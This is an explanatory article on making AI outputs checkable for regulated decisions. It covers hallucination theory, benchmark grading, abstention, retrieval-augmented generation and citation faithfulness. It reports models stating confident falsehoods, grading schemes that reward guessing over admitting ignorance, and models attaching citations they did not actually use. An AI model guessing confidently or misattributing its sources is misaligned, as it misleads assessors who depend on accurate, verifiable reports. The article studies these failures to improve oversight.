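# Making AI outputs traceable, calibrated and checkable for regulated decisions, and the limits of the methods

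## What must an AI output be before a regulated decision can rest on it?

A regulated decision is one that a law or an authority requires someone to justify on record, such as approving a drug or limiting how much of a chemical workers may breathe in. The evidence for such a decision can fill many thousands of pages. Regulators, and the companies and scientists who report to them, now use large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate replies to prompts) to find, extract and summarise that evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration reportedly uses one to support reviews of clinical protocols and to help choose sites for inspection (Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*).

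Language models can produce a fluent statement that is false or that their sources do not support, which researchers call a hallucination, and a reader cannot detect the error from the sentence alone. To address this, engineers and statisticians can make the model answer from supplied documents, test its statements with a second program, attach confidence scores, set a statistical upper bound on the error rate, log every step, or have a person review the result. How much of this an output needs depends on its context of use, meaning the specific task, role and scope for which someone will rely on it. An occasional error does little harm in a summary that helps a scientist decide which papers to read first, but it could do much more in a number used to set a legal limit.

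### An invented example: 1,000 animal studies

The following case is invented, but the procedure resembles what toxicologists do. An authority wants to set an exposure limit for a chemical and has 1,000 reports of animal studies. In each study, groups of rats or mice received different daily doses, and the report gives the highest dose at which the investigators saw no harm (the no-observed-adverse-effect level). An AI assistant processes the reports and returns one value for each. A human assessor takes the lowest value she considers reliable, divides it by 100 as a safety margin (ten for the difference between animals and people, and ten for differences among people), and proposes the result as the limit.

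Suppose that report 412 gives a value of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the lowest of all, and that the assistant returns 50. The other 999 values are right, and the lowest of those is 20. The assessor will propose a limit of 0.2 where the evidence supports 0.05. Her limit is four times too high even though 99.9% of the values are right, because it depends on the lowest value and so errors don't average out. Rechecking the lowest few values would not catch the mistake, because it has moved report 412 into the middle of the list.

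### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

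P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Picking a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling.

Suppose the text so far is "The highest dose without adverse effects was", and only three continuations have any real chance: 50 with a score of 2, 5 with a score of 1, and 500 with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so roughly 24 of every hundred runs will give the right answer, 5. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of 50 to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the top-scoring token every time. This makes the output deterministic, at least in principle (the same input gives the same output), but in this case the output is always wrong. People sometimes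 mistake the repeatability that comes from a low temperature for accuracy.

The scores come from training, in which developers repeatedly adjust the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in a huge body of text, then adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer. A probable sentence is therefore one that resembles what people write in that context, or what raters liked. Very often such a sentence is also true, because reliable information is common in the training text. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call the models "incidental truth tellers" because, on their account, a true answer is an accident of probability and human feedback. Hickok, who leads a group that campaigns for stricter government purchasing of AI, goes further and argues that language models have no mechanism for determining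 whether something is factual.

That argument would be too strong as a forecast of how often the models err. Wachter and colleagues list measures that improve reliability, such as curated training data, expert feedback and adversarial testing, and a model with report 412 in its prompt will usually assign a high probability to the number printed there. The argument holds for the sampling step, where nothing checks whether the sentence is true. The 67% in the example is the probability that the token "50" comes next. Testing is needed to find out whether it also indicates how likely report 412 is to contain a 50.

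Wachter and colleagues consider obvious hallucinations less dangerous than subtle inaccuracies in a confident tone, which can convince experts too. An assistant that returned "purple" for report 412, for example, would do no damage because the error would be obvious.

### True, honest, calibrated and verifiable

People who ask for "truthful" or "trustworthy" AI may mean any of four properties, and an output can have one without the others.

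Truth belongs to a claim, a single statement that can be true or false by itself. The toxicology case involves two claims that are easy to confuse. "Report 412 gives 5 milligrams" is true if the report gives that figure. "Five milligrams does these animals no harm" is about the animals, and it can be false even though the report says so, perhaps because the investigators examined too few rats or dismissed a change in liver weight that another toxicologist would have counted as harm. An extraction tool can support only the first claim, so the toxicologist remains responsible for judging the second.

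The distinction between honest and truthful AI comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. An assistant that misreads a badly scanned table and "believes" a value to be 50 is therefore honest when it returns 50, even though the answer is wrong.

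Evans and colleagues recommend enforcing truthfulness rather than honesty, for two reasons. Truthfulness can be judged without settling what it means for a program to believe something. A standard of honesty would also leave a loophole, because where the incentives to state falsehoods are strong, developers could end up with systems that hold convenient false beliefs and so pass every honesty check. Since no system is always right, they propose prohibiting "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This rule is attractive for a regulator because it becomes stricter as the technology improves. But somebody has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and that level will differ between a reading list and an exposure limit.

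A confidence score is a system's estimate of the chance that an output is correct. The system is calibrated if its scores match its results, so that 80% of the outputs it scores at 80% are correct. Calibration is a property of many outputs together, so one wrong output does not show that a system is uncalibrated, just as one rainy day does not refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated system can still be wrong often, as long as its scores are low enough to match.

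A claim is verifiable if someone other than its author can check it with reasonable effort. In practice, this means the claim comes with a source span, the exact passage, table cell or figure that is supposed to support it. A false claim can also be verifiable, and its source span makes the error easier to catch. If the assistant wrongly reports "50 milligrams, page 37, table 6", an assessor can refute it in a minute, whereas she would have to read the entire report to check a correct value with no source. Verifiability matters so much in regulated work because an assessor who receives 1,000 values from the assistant doesn't already know which are correct and needs a way to check them.

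### "Truth-seeking" in US government purchasing

In ordinary speech, a person or an inquiry is truth-seeking if it looks for evidence on both sides, drops views that the evidence contradicts and admits what remains open. The term entered American procurement rules on 23 July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The truth-seeking principle says that models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or ...".

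So the principle covers truth and comes close to covering calibration, but it gives no number that anyone could test. It doesn't address whether a reader can check an answer.

Trump argues for the rule on the grounds that ideology built into a model makes its outputs less accurate. In the order, he wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate the private market, but that as a buyer it has an obligation to refuse models that sacrifice truthfulness to an agenda. His leading example was a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in the images it generated. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet, likewise presents the order as protection against bias that comes at the expense of accuracy. This is a reasonable argument about purchasing, because a buyer may insist on accuracy, and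 a slant that a developer has deliberately added is hard to see from outside. But all three examples in the order concern that kind of slant, and two of them concern pictures, although the rule is about text. The error in report 412 is not ideological, so a model could fully satisfy the neutrality principle and still return 50.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turned the order into instructions for agencies in its memo of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Every new contract for a language model must contain terms on the two principles. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary document on the model, system or data, guidance for users and a channel for complaints about outputs. Features that make a model cite its sources, or otherwise show where an output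 came from, appear only in a longer list of things an agency may ask about if it wants more assurance. Hickok objects that vendors evaluate themselves and receive the complaints, with no requirement for independent testing. The assessor has a further difficulty, because such documents describe a model in general and she has to decide about one value at a time.

Another objection is that no single standard of truth fits every use of these models. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan raises it in an article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, about a separate draft order that also prioritized truth, this one on state AI laws. He writes that a mathematical formula is true because it coheres with a formal system and an observation is true because it corresponds to a fact, while ethical statements may be true in some other way or be open to lasting dispute. Because one product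 now serves research, creative writing and decision-making, he calls holding all its outputs to one standard a "lofty goal". He also distinguishes truth from accuracy, which is a statistical measure. A model can be 99% accurate within the bounds of its training data and still mislead because the data is missing something.

This is a strong argument against a general rule for general-purpose models, but a much weaker one against a rule for a narrow task. A tool that extracts doses, for example, can be judged by whether each value matches the report. OMB concedes part of the point in a footnote, where it expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. It is still unclear who should judge contested cases. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that political interests could capture any body that arbitrates truth and use it for propaganda or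 censorship. They wanted rules that stop egregious untruths while allowing reasonable disagreement.

Both the order and the memo were in force in late October 2026. The memo lapses in December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The Energy Department put the memo into effect for its own contracts in May 2026 with *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The Pentagon issued contract templates dated 20 October, with a reminder that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Pentagon contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

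The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies use, has meanwhile relaxed its truthfulness requirement. Its June 2026 draft required contractors to ensure that a model was truthful. The final clause, in effect since 19 October, requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government keeps the right to test models for truthfulness and to suspend their use. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". That seems right, because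 a vendor whose model samples its outputs from a probability distribution can promise effort, and perhaps a measured error rate on a stated task, but not that each answer will be true.

### What the assessor needs for each value

The assessor therefore needs something that travels with every value. For report 412, correctly extracted this time, an adequate entry might look like this (again, all invented):

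| Item | Entry for report 412 |
|---|---|
| Value | 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, rats of both sexes |
| Source | Page 37, table 6, second row; page 41, the sentence in which the investigators name this dose |
| Confidence | 93%, from a scoring method tested on 200 reports that toxicologists had already read |
| Record | Report file and version, model version, instructions, settings, raw output, time, later corrections |
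| Responsible person | The assessor who compared the value with the table and accepted it, with the date |

The source lets her check the value without reading the whole report. The citation has to give the exact location, because "report 412" alone leaves her 200 pages to search. The source also has to support the value, since a real source may not.

She can use the confidence scores to decide which values to check. Suppose the assistant gives 900 values a score of 99% and the other 100 a score of 70%, and the scores are calibrated. She should then expect about 9 errors in the large group and 30 in the small one. By checking the 100 low-scoring values against their sources, she can remove about three-quarters of the errors, and she can expect about 9 to remain. A system that gave all 1,000 values a score of 96.1% would also be calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help her choose which values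 to check. It would lack discrimination, the ability of the scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. She also needs abstention, which means that the assistant leaves a blank when a report contains no usable value. Without it, the assistant will tend to fill in all 1,000 values, even where the reports don't support them.

The record is needed because a manufacturer may challenge the limit two years later. By then the vendor may have replaced the model, and a new run with random sampling may give a different value anyway. The authority then has to show what happened the first time from an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record of inputs, versions, outputs, approvals and changes that nobody can alter unnoticed. The GSA clause similarly requires the vendor to summarize the steps the system recorded when it retrieves documents or works in several steps, but not to explain the model's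 internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

The last row is there because a program cannot answer to a court or a parliament. OMB wants humans to be accountable for agency decisions that involve language models. A name and a date formally meet that requirement, but they mean little if the person named never opened table 6. People tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, and an assessor who has just found 300 correct values in a row will be tempted to accept the next one unchecked.

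## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model towards preferred answers. Pretraining makes some invented facts hard to avoid, and post-training often rewards the model for stating them instead of answering "I don't know".

### Facts that appear only once

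Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a base model will produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule or a pattern. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Sums are not arbitrary in this sense, because a model that has learnt the rules of addition can get a new sum right. In words, the bound is

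share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The left side includes only the arbitrary facts that the model produces. The share of facts seen once is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training text divided by the number of documents, assuming for simplicity that each document holds at most one fact. Miscalibration is how far the model's probabilities for pieces of information differ from their frequency in real text. The corrections are small when the training text is large and possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. The bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets if no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

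The intuition comes from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species in her notebook. That share, one in five, is also a rough estimate of the chance that the next bird she sees will belong to a species she hasn't logged.

If a training text contains 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in the text, then about 20% of further notices would give a birthday that the text lacks. A calibrated base model reproduces the proportions of real text, so about 20% of the birthdays it generates must also be new. If it only repeated birthdays from its training text, it would give those too much probability. But the model cannot distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones for a person whose birthday is not in its training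 text, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. These false birthdays will be worded as confidently as the rest. Kalai and Vempala note in a footnote that a model is unlikely to interrupt a statement with "I have no idea" if its training text contains no such retractions.

The bound does not imply errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala expect these to include the titles of most scientific articles, which appear in indexes, on CVs and on university websites. Models have still invented many references, and they suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. They also see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because a program that can check each statement against the document can filter out the false ones. The theorem therefore does not explain why an assistant would return 50 for report 412 when the report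 gives 5, and explaining such errors requires separate evidence.

### From generating to judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to prompts, to answers of "I don't know" and to errors of every kind. They start from a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A judge receives a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half drawn at random from the possible errors, and has to label each one. Any base model can serve as the judge. If there are *E* possible errors, the judge accepts a statement when the model's probability of producing it is above 1/*E*, and rejects it otherwise. The model's own error rate then obeys

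rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgements − (valid statements / possible errors) − miscalibration

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the judge's mixture. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the possible errors. The model produces each of these with a probability above 1/*E*, so together they make up more than 10% of its output, but they add only 5 percentage points to the judge's misjudgement rate. Valid statements that the judge wrongly rejects also add to that rate, and the two corrections account for them. If no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with unseen birthdays, the judge can do no better than guess at random. It then misjudges half the statements, and nearly everything the model generates on the subject is false.

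Kalai and his colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The link to judging also points to causes of error that statisticians already understand. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Counting is awkward because the model receives the word as a few tokens instead of letters, not because it lacks a fact. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets the count right. Better models can therefore remove some errors that more data would not. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text or from questions unlike anything in it.

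### Grading that rewards guessing

In post-training, developers could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer, a blank or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits what it doesn't know, and developers compete on these scores.

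A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had slightly higher accuracy, at 24% against 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

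Kalai and colleagues propose to put a confidence target *t* into the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive exactly when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than the target *t*. At a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

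| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Average value of a guess with a 60% chance | Average value of a guess with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | +0.50 |

A model needs to be told the confidence target because the right one depends on the use, perhaps 0.5 for a reading list and 0.9 or more for an exposure limit. Testers can then repeat the questions at several targets and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty for wrong answers rises. Kalai and colleagues want these targets added to the main tests that developers already compete on, since they expect a separate hallucination test to have little influence while dozens of leaderboards reward guessing.

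Kalai and colleagues prove that ordinary grading rewards guessing and document how common such grading is. The mathematics is hard to dispute, but the causal claim is less secure because they do not measure how many of a model's errors come from developers pursuing high scores, as opposed to, say, raters who like a definite answer. Their rule also treats all errors alike, as they acknowledge, so giving a value of 6 instead of 5 would be penalized as much as giving 50.

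### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. It treats a model as a program that returns one answer to every question, and the truth as a function that assigns each question one correct answer. By this definition, a model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

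The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. Imagine a table with a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. We can construct a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on question 1, from the second model's answer on question 2, and so on down the diagonal, so every model in the table is wrong on at least one question. A variant of the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

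No program that always answers can be right about every truth a computer could compute. Some of the tasks it can't manage are easy to state. For example, a full list of the 40-letter strings that use only A and B has more than a trillion entries. A model whose running time grows only moderately with the length of the question will fail on long enough versions of this task.

The theorem has much weaker implications for ordinary use. Its proof constructs a "truth" specifically to make the models fail, and nothing suggests that the doses in toxicology reports behave like that. The proof also assumes only that language models are computer programs, so it applies equally to a spreadsheet. Errors on infinitely many questions can also be rare in practice. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would satisfy the theorem, and hardly any user would notice. *Hallucinations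 are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this argument.

Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample: a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues, who concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge. The example shows that a system that may abstain can avoid errors, but the system it describes is nearly useless. Neither argument gives an error rate for a model that answers most questions and declines some.

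The counterexample also shows that the calibration condition in the theorems is different from the calibration of confidence scores. The database program breaks the condition because its output doesn't resemble the range of text in the world. Yet if it attached a confidence score of 100% to each answer, those scores would be perfectly calibrated. So the theorems do not force an assessor to choose between truthful answers and calibrated confidence scores, although whether real systems provide both has to be measured.

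### How often current models err and abstain

Testers measure how often models state falsehoods by asking them short factual questions, without supplying documents, and sorting the replies into right, wrong and not attempted. OpenAI did this in 2024 with SimpleQA, described in *Introducing SimpleQA*. Some of SimpleQA's reference answers turned out to be wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, which models must answer without tools.

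A larger test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. A language model generated the initial 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, a wrong answer loses 1 point and the confidence target is 0.5.

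Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. It is not the chance that an answer is wrong. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each got 39% of questions right, and their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. So Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%.

Only three models scored above zero when AA-Omniscience launched, and the best reached 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, despite a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 33 points on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% right, but scored only 20 because it was wrong on about 37% of the questions. In early September, GPT-6 Astra led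 with 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, so scores on the new 3,000-question version, v1.1, are not comparable with older ones. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led v1.1 with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models do about equally well on the published questions and on those the company keeps private, so they are unlikely to have simply memorised the published ones.

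Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. This is fair if reliability means having the answer, but Carbon fell short of a perfect score mostly because it left questions without a full answer. Its net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the remaining 37% or so (the figures are rounded). Fable 5.1 was right more often, on 68% of the questions, but also wrong more often, on about 22%.

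### What abstention costs

The trade-off between wrong answers and unanswered questions is clearest in two models with almost the same net score. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports that, on the older question set, Gemini 4 Argon got 51% right with a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a hallucination rate of 51%. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* puts Astra's hallucination rate at 54%, which makes little difference. The other rows in this table are calculated from these figures.

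| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 51% | 63% |
| Wrong | about 7% | about 19% |
| No full answer | about 42% | about 18% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 44 | 44 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 29 | 6 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 points | −15 | −107 |

Argon gives 12 fewer right answers per hundred questions than Astra, and 12 fewer wrong ones. Which model is preferable depends on how serious an error is. Astra scores higher under ordinary grading, which doesn't penalise wrong answers. The two tie if each wrong answer loses one point, and Argon scores higher if it loses more. At a penalty of nine points, both would do better to leave every question blank, although a model told about the penalty might answer fewer questions and score higher.

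A low hallucination rate means little by itself, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. It had declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it failed to get right, and a program that declined every question would have an even lower rate. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy for 10% of its overall model ranking and the avoidance of hallucination for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a model can now gain in a prominent ranking by not guessing.

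The better model for a user depends mostly on whether anyone will check its answers. Out of 1,000 questions like those in the new test, Carbon would answer about 630 and get 7% of those wrong. Fable 5.1 would answer up to 900 and get about 24% of those wrong. Carbon is therefore much safer for anyone who acts on the answers unchecked. A researcher who looks up every answer anyway may prefer Fable 5.1, because it would give her about 90 more right answers, though also many more wrong ones.

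These percentages do not apply to the assessor with her 1,000 animal studies, because the tests measure recall and her assistant reads documents. But she faces the same trade-off between errors and blanks, and blanks can also do harm. Suppose her assistant abstains whenever a scan is hard to read, and report 412 is a bad scan. If she ignores the blanks, her limit will be four times too high, as it was when the assistant misread the report, even though every value it returned this time was correct. She has to read the reports it left blank, and the time this takes is one drawback of a low error rate.

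## Does answering from retrieved sources make a model reliable?

A model that answers from supplied documents doesn't have to remember the facts it states. Engineers call this grounding and usually do it with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them, in most systems with citations. This solves the problem of recalling facts that occur only once in the training text, because those facts are now in the prompt. Users can also update the documents without retraining the model. But RAG adds several steps between the evidence and the reader, and a mistake in any of them can end up in the answer.

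### From a collection of reports to a cited answer

Somebody first has to choose the corpus, the documents that the system may search. If nobody gave report 412 to the authority, no later step can recover it. A corpus can also contain a superseded report or a retracted article, which the search program will treat like any other document unless someone has recorded its status. An answer can accurately reflect an unreliable source, so *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) examines whether a cited page is credible as well as whether it supports the answer.

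Invented references also appear in peer-reviewed journals. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that an audit in *The Lancet* screened 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. That is only about one paper in 900, but the rate has grown more than twelvefold since 2023.

A program then splits each document into short chunks. For *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) split Wikipedia into 100-token chunks and put the page title in front of each. Splitting causes the most trouble with tables. Suppose table 6 in report 412 has one column for the concentration of the chemical in the feed (50 milligrams per kilogram of feed) and another for the resulting dose (5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight). A chunk that starts below the column headings contains both numbers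 but doesn't show which is the dose.

Next comes the index, which makes the chunks searchable. A keyword index lists the words in each chunk. A vector index uses a second model to turn each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same to the question and compares the two, often with the formula

similarity = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

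where **q** is the list for the question and **d** the list for the chunk. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. A keyword search for "no-observed-adverse-effect level" would miss an old report that says "the animals tolerated 5 milligrams without ill effects", and a vector search would probably find it. On the other hand, toxicologists write their reports to a template, so a vector search can easily confuse two reports on related chemicals. Neither method will find a table that the scanner turned into gibberish.

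The system then ranks the chunks and discards most of them. Wallat and colleagues used a keyword formula that scores each chunk by the words it shares with the question, with more points for rare words. They kept the best 30 chunks, had another model reorder them, and put the top five in the prompt. This works when a few passages contain the answer, but no system can answer "Which of the 1,000 studies gives the lowest harmless dose?" from five chunks, however well it ranks them. The assessor's assistant has to search each report separately and return one value for each. A spreadsheet can then find the lowest.

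Information can also be lost before it reaches the prompt. One system for interpreting cell images retrieves at most ten articles per query and cuts long sections off after 5,000 characters, so a table further down never reaches the model. Many current models could take in all of report 412 at once, which would avoid the cutting and ranking within that report, but they could not take in all 1,000 reports.

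A retrieved passage makes the model more likely to write the correct answer but does not guarantee it. The model may mistake the feed concentration for the dose and return 50. It may also mishandle conflicting reports. Suppose report 412 describes liver damage in rats at 15 milligrams, and report 730 describes none in the same strain at 40. An accurate summary would mention both, but a model can easily write that the liver was unaffected.

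Models can miss contradictions even within a single paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested several models on research about microbes and cancer, in which a human evaluator had found 13 contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each found one of them, and the other models found none. GPT-5 also found five that the human had missed, so the models seem to notice different things from a human reader. The models tested are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

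The last step is to attach the citations. In many systems the model generates them like any other text, so it can state a correct value but cite the wrong report.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers measure the quality of citations with two ratios:

citation recall = claims that their citations support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

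(Recall in this sense has nothing to do with a model's memory.) Here is an invented answer with four claims:

| Claim | Passages cited | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The highest harmless dose in report 412 was 5 milligrams. | Report 412, table 6; report 412, page 41 | 2 of 2 |
| At 15 milligrams, the rats had liver damage. | Report 412, page 44; report 98, page 12, on skin irritation in mice | 1 of 2 |
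| Report 730 found no liver damage at 40 milligrams. | Report 730, page 3, a list of contents | 0 of 1 |
| None of the studies found an effect on fertility. | None | – |

The citations support two of the four claims, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations support their claim, so citation precision is 60%. The claim about report 730 counts as a failure even if it is true, because a reader who follows the citation cannot confirm it.

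A system can improve both ratios by making fewer claims. Without the last two claims, the answer would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 75%, but the assessor would no longer learn that report 730 conflicts with report 412. The ratios also don't measure omissions, so an answer that cites 20 studies perfectly but leaves out report 412 would score 100% on both. And no single passage can support the claim about fertility or "the lowest value is 5", the basis for the exposure limit, because both claims depend on all 1,000 reports.

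### Whether the model used the passage it cites

A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage also caused the model to make the claim. A model that learnt in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this from memory and then pick a retrieved document to cite. If it cites a page that states the fact, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is also incorrect. Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards, so their citations are unfaithful by design.

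Wallat and colleagues looked for such after-the-fact citations in Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents. They had it answer questions using Wikipedia and noted the phrases to which it attached citations, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". Then they added one of these phrases to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

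The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. This overstates the result, because 57% is the share of doctored documents that the model cited, and its ordinary citations may be better. A relevant document with the right phrase added also looks a little like real support. Still, two or three stray words at the end of a page shouldn't cause a model to cite it, and in the experiment they often did with this 2024 model.

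A model can also give the right answer but cite irrelevant evidence for it. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) describes a biomedical research agent, running on the model Gemma, that had to decide whether the literature supported a claim about how reactive oxygen molecules activate a protein when neurons die. The agent correctly answered that it did, but cited a sentence about how such molecules sense the size of microbes. A grader who checked only the verdict would have counted this as a success.

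Faithfulness matters for the values the assessor does not check. If she opens table 6 and finds the 5 there, it hardly matters to her whether the assistant took it from the report or from its training. An assistant may have learned the published values for a well-studied chemical in training, and so do well on familiar reports but badly on new ones. She can test for this by changing the 5 to a 7 throughout a copy of the report and running the assistant again. If it still returns 5, it did not take the value from the report. Wallat and colleagues propose a general version of this test, in which altering the relevant information in a cited document should make the model change its answer or base it on something else.

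### What audits of citations have found

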